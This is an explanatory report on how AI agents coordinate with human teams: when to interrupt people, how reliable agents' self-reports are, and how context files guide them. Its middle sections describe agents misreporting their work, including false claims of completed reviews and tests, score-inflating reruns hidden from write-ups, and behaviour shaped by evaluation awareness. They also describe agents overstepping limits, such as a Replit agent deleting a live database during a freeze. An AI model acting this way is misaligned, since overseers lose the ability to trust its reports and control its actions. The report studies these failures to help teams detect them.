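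That relationship doesn't prove that pushing information causes good performance, because a team that is keeping up with its work has more time to write updates. The experimenter was also a better pilot, with an individual score of 854, compared with 765 for the novices and 608 for the software. Some of the advantage of the experimenter's teams must have come from better flying.

The experiment is outdated as evidence about agents. The software pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates steps in human thinking, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It had trouble with ordinary chat, so participants received sample messages to copy. The instructions warned that it would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint "H-area", which a current language model would do easily. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates. The experimenter's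 teams are still informative because their other two members were as inexperienced as everyone else. One member who asked for and passed on the right information at the right time, and flew well, was enough to make them the best teams in the study.

### A rule for speaking up

The drone crews had nothing to do but fly the mission, whereas an office worker who gets a message from an agent is usually in the middle of something else. A simple rule takes this into account. Let *p* be the chance that a message changes what somebody does, *g* the time it saves if they learn the news now and not later, and *c* the time the interruption costs everybody who receives it. The agent should speak when

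*p* × *g* > *c*.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied similar expected-value reasoning to software assistants in 1999. The cost *c* includes the time people take to get back to what they were doing, which for programmers can be longer than the interruption itself.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a message has a 20% chance of saving a colleague 60 minutes, which is an average saving of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. If reading it and getting back to work takes the colleague 5 minutes, the agent should send it. The agent should not post it in a channel where ten people each lose 5 minutes, because they would lose 50 minutes in total. If only one person can act on the news, the message still saves time overall when it interrupts two people but not when it interrupts three, so choosing the recipient matters as much as choosing the moment.

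Timing matters because *g* includes only what people gain by knowing now. On the 3rd, *g* was zero because the news that the email was ready could have waited for a daily summary at no loss. But when the email was an hour from going out, a warning about its date could not wait.

The rule can justify messages that usually turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the launch date has changed since the support manager's request, and that the team would need 20 hours to correct and apologise for a wrong email. Checking the date then saves 60 minutes on average, which is enough to justify interrupting all four people for 5 minutes each, even though the date will be unchanged 19 times out of 20. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake in a file name that takes two minutes to correct, a message saves only six seconds on average.

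The hard part is estimating *p*. The launch agent had not read the meeting notes, so it would have put the chance of a changed date too low. A team can avoid this by setting the estimate for a whole class of actions, for example by requiring a message before any email to all customers. The rule also treats each message separately, although every useless one makes people less likely to read the next. It also combines different people's time. If the engineer loses five minutes to save the support manager an hour, the team gains, but the engineer may still mute the agent.

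### Programmers and an assistant that interrupts

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, studied the effects of letting a language model decide when to help. They built three versions of a programming assistant on GPT-4 and had 18 people write a small program with each. The first acted almost entirely on request. The second also sent messages and edited the code unasked. The third added a cursor and a status message to show people what it was working on, and attached conversations to particular parts of the code.

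The assistant stepped in unasked 398 times. Participants used 212 of these interventions (53%) and ignored or didn't notice another 138 (35%). The remaining 48 (12%) were disruptions, in which a participant stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or reversed it. If each disruption had taken five minutes (an invented figure), the useful interventions would have had to save just over a minute each to make up for the lost time.

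Timing made a large difference. Participants engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed a change of several lines, and 67% of those after they ran the program. Both are natural breaks, when people have just finished a step and often want a reaction. But participants ignored about half of the interventions that came when they completed a block of code. Many of these messages only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the person needed more help, so they were unlikely to change what the person did.

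Two other signals sometimes misled the assistant. It treated a pause in typing as a sign that the person had attention to spare, but participants said they were often thinking hard then. It also treated code comments as requests, which often worked (69% engagement), but some people write comments as notes to themselves and found a response distracting. When one participant turned down the assistant's offer to write some import statements, it replied "Great" and wrote them.

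Participants took about 19 seconds to interpret each of the assistant's contributions when it could act unasked and 35 seconds when it waited for requests, but they didn't finish their programs significantly faster. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the first version 1.6, the second 4.6 and the third 3.8. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although participants' comments suggest that seeing the assistant at work made it less disruptive.

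*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit. In the study, 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made suggestions, all using GPT-4o. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could expand or ignore. The standard version offered three suggestions when the student had been idle for a few seconds, but waited at least 20 seconds between sets. If the student started typing again before the suggestions were ready, it didn't show them. A second version could also preview each change in the student's code. The third, "persistent" version cut the minimum wait between sets to 5 seconds and offered five suggestions at a time.

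| Version | Gain in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

The persistent version improved the students' work about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of them preferred it to having no suggestions. Some called it distracting or annoying. Students using it opened more suggestions than those with the standard version (9.5 per task compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant. A team that judged an agent only by its output could miss the irritation until people switched the agent off.

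The proactive assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant could not, so some of the gain may have come from better information rather than from timing. One student called the ordinary chat "pretty useless" because it couldn't see the code.

But students also said that the suggestions covered things they hadn't known to ask about. An assistant that only answers questions can't do this, however much access it has. Of the 69 suggestions students formally accepted, 18 pointed out hidden errors and 18 proposed new features, while only one explained existing code and one pointed to documentation. In the rule's terms, people accepted messages with a high *p*.

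Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models can probably judge better what a programmer needs, so a larger share of their messages would be useful, but a person would still take as long to recover from a useless one.

### Choosing whom to tell

Pu and Chen's assistants each worked with one person, so they never had to choose whom to tell. Agents in team channels do, and some can already post without being asked, as Claude Tag does in its ambient mode. Lindley and colleagues recommend sending information to the particular people who need it. They draw on Christian Heath and Paul Luff's study of London Underground control room staff, which described how subtly colleagues let each other know what mattered to whom. To choose the right people, an agent must know who is responsible for what. The best person for the launch agent to tell was the product lead, who sets the date, but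 the support manager had made the request, and an agent would naturally reply to the person who gave it the task.

Recipients also differ in how much they can take in. Xiaocong Fan and John Yen (2011) studied teams of pairs, each with one person and one software agent. The agent estimated its partner's mental load with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unseen from what can be observed, and the agents took these estimates into account when they shared information. The estimates helped team members develop a shared mental model. The benefit grew when the agents could send more messages, presumably because an agent that can send only one message has less opportunity to overload anyone. But the method depends on a good estimate of load, and Pu's assistant misjudged load when it mistook thinking for idleness.

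When someone needs information but not urgently, the agent can wait for a natural break or put it where that person will look next. Lindley and colleagues also recommend checkpoints at key moments in the work, which don't depend on the agent suspecting a mistake.

Messages from people to agents demand much less time and attention than messages from agents to people. An agent doesn't lose its train of thought when the product lead writes "The launch is on the 17th", so the message takes only a few seconds of the lead's time and a little space in the context window. People can therefore push news to an agent that they would hesitate to send to ten colleagues. The agent can also pull information from documents while taking up almost none of anyone's time. Before it interrupts a person with a question, it should check whether the notes in the project folder already answer it.

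### Silence or interruption

There is some evidence for having agents speak up, from the launch team and from the drone experiment, in which the teams that exchanged the most updates also performed best. There is also some for having them wait. Participants in Pu's study ignored or rejected almost half of the unasked help, and the students who passed more tests with the persistent assistant would still rather have done without it. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy, became notorious for offering help based on guesses about what people were doing in their documents.

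These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the benefits and harms of speaking up differed. A drone pilot who doesn't hear about the next target can't do the job, while a programmer who misses a suggestion can usually carry on. Speaking up makes most sense when the recipient doesn't know there is anything to ask, the information will soon be useless, or a mistake would be hard to undo. Waiting is better when people are concentrating, when they can easily find the information themselves, or when the agent is only guessing at what they need.

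| What the launch agent notices | What it should do |
|---|---|
| An email to all customers goes out in an hour, and nobody has confirmed the date for several days | Ask the product lead now |
| The meeting notes contradict the date in the queued email | Hold the email and tell the support manager and product lead |
| Customers are asking more questions about payments than last week | Put it in the engineer's daily summary |
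| The lawyer has stopped typing halfway through a paragraph | Wait |
| A draft has two spelling mistakes | Correct them and let the version history show it |

People also differ in when they want help. Three of Pu's participants welcomed it after a program error, while two others feared that it would introduce more errors and make the problem harder to find. Several of Chen's students wanted to set the frequency of suggestions or turn them off. A team can let each person choose for most messages, but not for warnings about actions that affect everyone. If the product lead had muted the launch agent's routine updates, the lead should still have received the question about the customer email.

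## Can a team rely on an agent's account of its own work?

On the 5th, the launch agent posts in the team's channel, "The launch email has gone to all customers." That is true, but it leaves out the launch date given in the email, and the product lead moves on. If the agent had written "I've told all customers that we launch on the 10th", the lead would have seen that the date was wrong and could have sent a correction before lunch. Most people on a team learn what an agent did from messages like this, so an omission can mislead them as badly as an error.

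### Every report leaves something out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its final message covers. They compared these messages with the software's logs of the agents' tool calls, using data from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, while the median final message made four claims. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

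A report that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. Omitted actions are also only a weak sign of trouble. Reports left out just 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

Omissions and careless wording do harm when they give readers a false belief that affects their work. The launch agent's report could mislead the team in five ways.

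| Failure | What the agent writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a relevant fact | "The launch email has gone to all customers." | The email gave the 10th |
| Compressing away uncertainty | "The emails that bounced went to old addresses." | The agent looked at one bounced email and guessed about the rest |
| Claiming completion without checking | "Every customer has received the email." | The email tool accepted the messages, and the agent never looked at the delivery results |
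| Reconstructing a reason after the fact | "I sent it on the 5th to give customers five days' notice." | The support manager's request named the 5th and gave no reason |
| Knowingly misstating | "I confirmed the date with the product lead." | The agent's own reasoning noted that it had asked nobody |

Only a knowing misstatement is deception, but the other failures can damage common ground just as much. In every case the product lead believes something false and has no reason to ask about it. The lead also can't tell from the message alone which failure occurred.

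### Final messages checked against the logs

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in 435 reports from SWE-chat against the preceding conversation and tool records. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

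A separate analysis of agents' mistakes covered 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different copy of the project from the one the user needed. Another reported a service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check applied to the previous version.

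Uncertainty also disappeared between one message and the next. In a session about an audio fault, a helper agent suggested that an audio stream might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that this type of stream carried no audio data, although nobody had isolated it as the cause.

Users had noticed all 339 of these mistakes, so the mix may differ among mistakes that nobody caught. The 37% figure comes from a separate random sample and doesn't have this problem, but it describes early adopters working on public code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

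In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and report how they had scoped the review. Each collection fitted in the model's context window and contained one to four planted defects. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs.

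| Coverage, and what the report said about it | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews therefore came with a misleading report. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to check what was left. The misleading reports also differed by model. When Claude Opus 5 missed files, it falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time and admitted the gap the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%.

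The rates are probably lower in routine work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they used only five scenarios.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' reports, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A team short of time can therefore usually accept reports of unfinished work and focus on checking claims of completion.

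### Why agents overstate their work

An agent writes its report from what remains in its context window. If the software has replaced the early part of a long session with a summary that omits a failed test, the agent may leave that test out of its report. But lost context can't explain most of the false claims about file reviews, because the agents still had their records of which files they had opened.

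An agent's report may also reflect its original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). If the launch agent planned to send the email and then check for bounced messages, but skipped the check, its report might still mention both steps. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six types and most reports make only a few claims. The researchers don't know whether reports drift toward the plan because of training, the way models summarise, or something else.

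Smyth and colleagues suggest that training can reward a model for falsely claiming success and withhold the reward if it admits to skipping steps, because a grader may see a convincing summary without seeing what is missing. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training contained no examples that distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their study didn't test either explanation.

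OpenAI blamed false claims by its older o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed the review in 48% of the runs where they had not.

Readers could catch many of these mistakes, but they rarely check. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed skimmed summaries, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less attentive to an agent's output as a task went on. When users in Yang and colleagues' cases did challenge a claim, resolving the issue took an average of 4.3 further user turns. The median case took 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and the mean was 12.7 minutes because some cases took far longer. Neither figure includes the time users spent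 reading and thinking.

### Overstatement and deception

When an agent's report is false, its team usually can't tell whether the agent knew that. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes, then told him that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin restored it anyway. The agent may have just stated a guess as fact, but either way, Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed it.

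An agent's written reasoning sometimes gives better evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

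Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. They wrote in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate the results, and Fable 5 acknowledged that it was repeating the training only in the hope of a better score. Its write-up referred to the repeats briefly, while Sol's left them out altogether. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or drew heavily on existing work.

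Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The models had recorded the problem with the reruns, which makes this closer to knowingly misstating something than to forgetting a step. But most of the damage came from what the models left out, so a reader who checked that each sentence was true could still have been misled. People had to check every result, which reduced the value of having an agent do the research.

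Developers publish their own tests of honesty in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic released a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5, in June. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology company, the card gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' study, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs, so a good score on one kind of report may not carry over to another. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's examination of 886 internal sessions, in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

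Tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

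OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its actions. The company confirmed the decision in September 2026, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within authorised tasks and of reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A newer model can therefore give a less accurate account of its work, so a team should recheck how far it can trust a model's account after an upgrade.

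### Accurate reports and faithful reasons

A report is accurate if it matches what the agent did. Stated reasoning is faithful if the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its answer. An agent's account can be accurate without being faithful, or faithful without being accurate. For example, the launch agent could correctly report that it sent the email on the 5th but invent a reason for choosing that day.

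Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

A log can show that an agent sent an email, but it seldom shows why. It can rule out some reasons, since an agent that never opened the meeting notes can't have followed them. To test a subtler reason, the engineer could copy the session, change one fact and see whether the result changes. If a copy of the launch agent still sends the email on the 5th after the engineer moves the launch to the end of the month, the agent did not choose that date to give five days' notice.

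### Linking each claim to evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that whenever an agent claims success, it should identify the version of the work it means, describe the test conditions, provide the supporting record and list anything still unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Under the proposal, the agent would have reported the test result and added that nobody had yet started the plugin in the real program.

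Claims about outcomes need particular care because a log of actions often can't confirm them. They made up 32% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the test files but never ran a test. The researchers suggest that software could mark such claims when the log contains no action that would verify them.

A link to a genuine record can still mislead. One agent wrote "All clean" after a code checker printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent had filtered out the rest of the output, and the checker could print that line even when it found errors. A reader who followed the link would have needed to know both facts to judge the agent's claim.

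The links also take time to follow, and their effect on people's decisions is untested. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which an interface for finding errors in agents' work raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. A report full of links could have the same effect if readers treat the links as proof without opening them.

### Recording what the agent did not do

A team can also give every report fixed fields for unfinished steps, unchecked results and assumptions. For the launch email, one field might read "Launch date: the 10th, from the original request, not confirmed since". The product lead would have noticed that line even if the rest of the report was about delivery.

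But asking for this information doesn't ensure that the agent gives it. Smyth and colleagues asked agents in their prompts to explain the scope of their reviews, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Ordinary software can fill in some fields more reliably. For example, it can compare the files in a request with the files in the log and list any that the agent never opened. This works for things that software can count, such as files, customers or tests, but not for assumptions that nobody thought to list.

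Agents could also respond to such fields by marking everything as uncertain. Yang and colleagues describe a report that listed seven places in a program as updated, although one of them, a button, had received only some of its supporting code. A useful correction would flag only the button, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress. They therefore recommend that tests of agents penalise excessive caution as well as overstatement.

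### A second model as checker

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker based on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log and looks for the kinds of mistakes they had found in the disputed reports. They tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with a baseline in which they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
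| Share of unfaithful claims it found | 87% | 60% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

These rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 60 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent claimed that installing some software had created a file. The installation normally creates that file, but FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers took both the patterns and the test reports from SWE-chat, and they have not tested FaithDetector on companies' private projects.

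An unsuitable checker can accept many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. On a sample of 99, it accepted 67% as supported, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. These claims were unusually difficult, but the model's errors mostly favoured the agent. Before relying on a checker, a team should therefore compare its judgements with a person's on reports from the team's own agent.

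Adding more agents can also create more reports to check. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When they required agents to delegate parts of a review to subagents, the agents covered more files. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agents did not disclose that they had not finished.

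Checking every claim equally would use up much of the time that the agent saves. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on the claims that determine what people accept, release or build on. By that standard, the launch team would check a claim about an email to every customer but could usually skip one about corrected spelling.

Even a perfect check of the launch agent's report against the log would have found no error, because the email had gone to all customers, as the agent said. To see what was missing, a checker would have needed the meeting notes as well as the log, and a reason to compare the two dates.

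## Do written context files give a team and its agents common ground?

The launch team could have written a standing instruction for its agent to compare the two dates. Software teams write such instructions in context files, which an agent reads to learn a project's facts and rules. These files are usually named AGENTS.md, which many companies' agents support, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project had 818 words of instructions.

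### What teams put in the files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files and sorted a sample of 332 by hand.

| Topic | Share of files that cover it |
|---|---|
| How to run tests | 75.9% |
| Coding style and other details of implementation | 70.8% |
| The software's architecture | 68.1% |
| Workflow, such as how to submit changes | 65.1% |
| The agent's own role and behaviour | 24.1% |
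| Security | 14.8% |
| How the project is planned and organised | 5.4% |

Most of this would help a newcomer write code that fits in, but little of it covers what the launch agent was missing, such as who sets a date or where the team records its decisions.

Context files tend to grow. Developers changed most of them more than once, typically one to three days apart. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and a typical deletion removed fewer than 15. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes a survey of 99 practitioners that helps explain this growth. Respondents changed rules mainly to correct an AI system's errors, usually by adding another prohibition. A context file is therefore partly a list of past mistakes, but readers often can't tell what those mistakes were. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions give no reason, and only 10.8% of projects cite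 an incident or other evidence anywhere.

The launch team's file might look like this:

```
# Launch project

- Write to customers in plain English.
- Save drafts in the emails folder.
- The product lead sets the launch date. The support manager
  answers for customer messages.
- The lawyer approves wording, not timing.
- Meeting notes are in the notes folder. Read new ones before
  sending anything to customers.
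- On the day of any email to all customers, ask the product lead
  to confirm the dates in it, because customers plan around them.
```

The first two instructions resemble most of what existing files contain. Either of the last two would probably have stopped the launch email. The file lists where to find the launch date instead of the date itself, because a copied date could become outdated.

### How the file reaches the agent

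*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of loading context files, based on the source code of eleven coding agents. OpenAI's Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's top folder down to the folder where the agent is working, with the most specific last. Mistral Vibe loads the top file at the start but adds a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. A rule about customer emails might therefore never load if the team kept it in the emails folder and the agent sent a message without reading anything there.

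A team can also leave a document for the agent to open when it seems relevant. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent has to realise that it needs the document. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that received no reminder opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

These differences matter when colleagues use different agents on the same project. Hermes, an open-source agent, looks for files in a fixed order and uses only the first kind it finds. Claude Code gained support for AGENTS.md only in September 2026, according to Zarzycki. Before that, an engineer using Codex and a product lead using Claude Code could have worked from the same folder while only the engineer's agent loaded the team's rules from AGENTS.md. Most projects that have both files make one point to the other, but 598 of 2,388 keep separate content in each. Claude Code also loads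 a personal file for each user, so one colleague's agent may follow rules that nobody else can see.

### Do agents produce better work with a file?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written context files, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from popular projects without such files. Each agent did the tasks without a context file and with one it had generated using its own recommended set-up command. On the 138 tasks, it also worked with the developers' file. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed tests it had not seen.

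Compared with having no context file, generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the other tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

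The agents did respond to the files, running more tests and reading more of the project when they had one. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But the overviews in many of the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. One older model, GPT-5.1 mini, spent steps searching for a context file whose text was already in its context window.

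Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, whether agents received the whole file in every prompt or a set of pages to open on demand. Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks from three projects, three times each, for 288 scored runs in total. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with either form of context. Codex passed 59% without a file, 57% with the whole file and 53% with the pages.

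Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one task, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. However, a team that always renews tokens in advance could say so in its context file, so the line between skill and knowledge is less clear than Khatri suggests. The experiment was also small, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

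One of the three files contained something the agent plainly needed, a warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without any context, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 with the file in the prompt and 1.67 with the same text available on demand, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, in a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, the pattern has a clear explanation, since an agent that knows the full set is slow can choose to run only the relevant tests.

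Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a broader saving. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. They looked at 50 results to make sure the agent had made real changes, but they did not test whether the code was correct.

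| | Correctness | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No significant change | More steps and higher cost |
| Khatri | No measurable change | Mostly unchanged; fewer slow test runs in one project |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not tested | Less time and less output |

The results on effort conflict less than they seem to. Lulla and colleagues measured time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured money, which includes the cost of the text a model reads at every step. Lulla's tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines each. Lulla and colleagues suspect that a file saves time by describing the project's layout, but Gloaguen's finding about overviews is evidence against this. A simpler explanation is that a file saves work when it includes a warning about something slow and adds work when it includes instructions for extra checks. A team may well want those checks,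 in which case the higher cost isn't evidence that the file has failed.

### What these experiments leave out

Hidden tests seldom show whether an agent followed a team's decision, such as avoiding a certain library, because code that breaks the decision can still work and pass. Gloaguen and Lulla also both had a language model write a detailed description of each task, which gave the agents most of what they needed and left them with less need for background from a file. Under a similar test, the launch agent would have received a complete request with the right date, so its score would not have shown whether it read the meeting notes.

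Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, directly measured whether agents follow the instructions in context files. They extracted instructions from 621 versions of these files and used a language model to write small programs that checked whether agents' real code changes complied. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check this way, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant change and 37.3% in none, with few in between. Instructions about the development process, such as how to submit work, had the lowest average compliance rate among the larger categories, at 34%, although the difference from other categories was not statistically robust.

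These rates are rough. Half the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and when a researcher inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 71% implemented the instruction correctly. Many rules also can't be checked from the finished code, such as an instruction to run a program that looks for style errors. Similarly, only a log of the files the agent opened could confirm that it had followed the launch file's instruction to read new notes. Agents may also do what some rules require even without the file, which would make the file look more effective than it is.

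Two experiments avoided that last problem by telling the agent to put the comment "@tracked" at the start of every function it wrote or changed, which no agent would do by chance. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable effect on compliance from the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in the file, or a contradictory rule in a second file. Within a session, however, each additional function lowered the odds that the agent would add the comment by about 5.6%, although the decline was uneven and McMillan had not planned to look for it.

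In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of this rule on 86 tasks. They counted a session as compliant only if the agent marked every function.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78% | 72% | 7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77% | 49% | 20% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify a function...") | 64% | 36% | Under 1% |
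| Prohibition ("Never add or modify a function without...") | 71% | 17% | Under 1% |

A fourth model almost never complied. Tsuchida and colleagues advise developers to avoid conditional wording. That is hard with many of a team's most important rules, such as "tell the support manager if the date moves", because they apply only in certain circumstances. The team could turn this one into a routine step, such as checking the date before every customer email, so that the agent doesn't first have to notice that something has changed.

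The mixed results for giving a reason don't show whether reasons are worth including, because a marker comment requires no interpretation. But the reason in the launch file could lead the agent to check a date in a text message too, even though the file mentions only emails.

All these studies examine what agents did, not whether the people on a team knew what was in the file or coordinated better because of it.

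### Writing down decisions

Some teams go beyond general rules and write specifications, which describe what they want to build, or decision records, which state what the team decided, when and why. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that a team should share these documents and keep their version history, instead of each developer keeping private instructions. In its example, an agent writes code to record refunds and uses the server's local time, as programmers commonly do, because the team's decision about which time to use is in a wiki that the agent hasn't loaded. The paper proposes moving the decision into the specification that the agent loads at the start of each session, so that reviewers don't have to keep correcting the same mistake.

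For the launch, a record might read: "3rd: launch moved from the 10th to the 17th because of a payment fault. Decided by the product lead. Replaces all earlier dates." This is far shorter than the meeting's discussion and makes clear that the new date is settled. It is also more explicit than the meeting notes because it names the date that no longer applies. But a record in a folder can go unread as easily as notes can. *Spec-Driven Development* argues for the practice but leaves open how often agents comply with the specification.

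### A presentation without acceptance

In Clark and Brennan's terms, a context file is a presentation without an acceptance. Somebody writes an instruction, the software loads it, and the agent starts work without showing how it has understood the instruction. McMillan points out that the file has no built-in confirmation that the agent has followed its rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. Loading shows only that the text reached the context window, which is a lower rung of Clark's ladder than acting on it.

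However, people share plenty of common ground without replying to each other. Employees, for example, assume that their colleagues know the rule on a sign by the door. A context file is better than a staff handbook in one respect, because the software can give the agent the full text in every session. The support manager would have good reason to believe that the agent had the instruction, but not that the agent would follow it.

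The file gives people much less reason to believe that their human colleagues have read it. Only 8.3% of the projects in Zarzycki's study address human contributors in their instructions. Suppose the support manager adds the rule about confirming dates and doesn't mention it to the product lead. On the 5th the agent asks the lead, "Can you confirm the 10th?" The lead doesn't know that an email to every customer depends on the answer, so may not reply until the afternoon.

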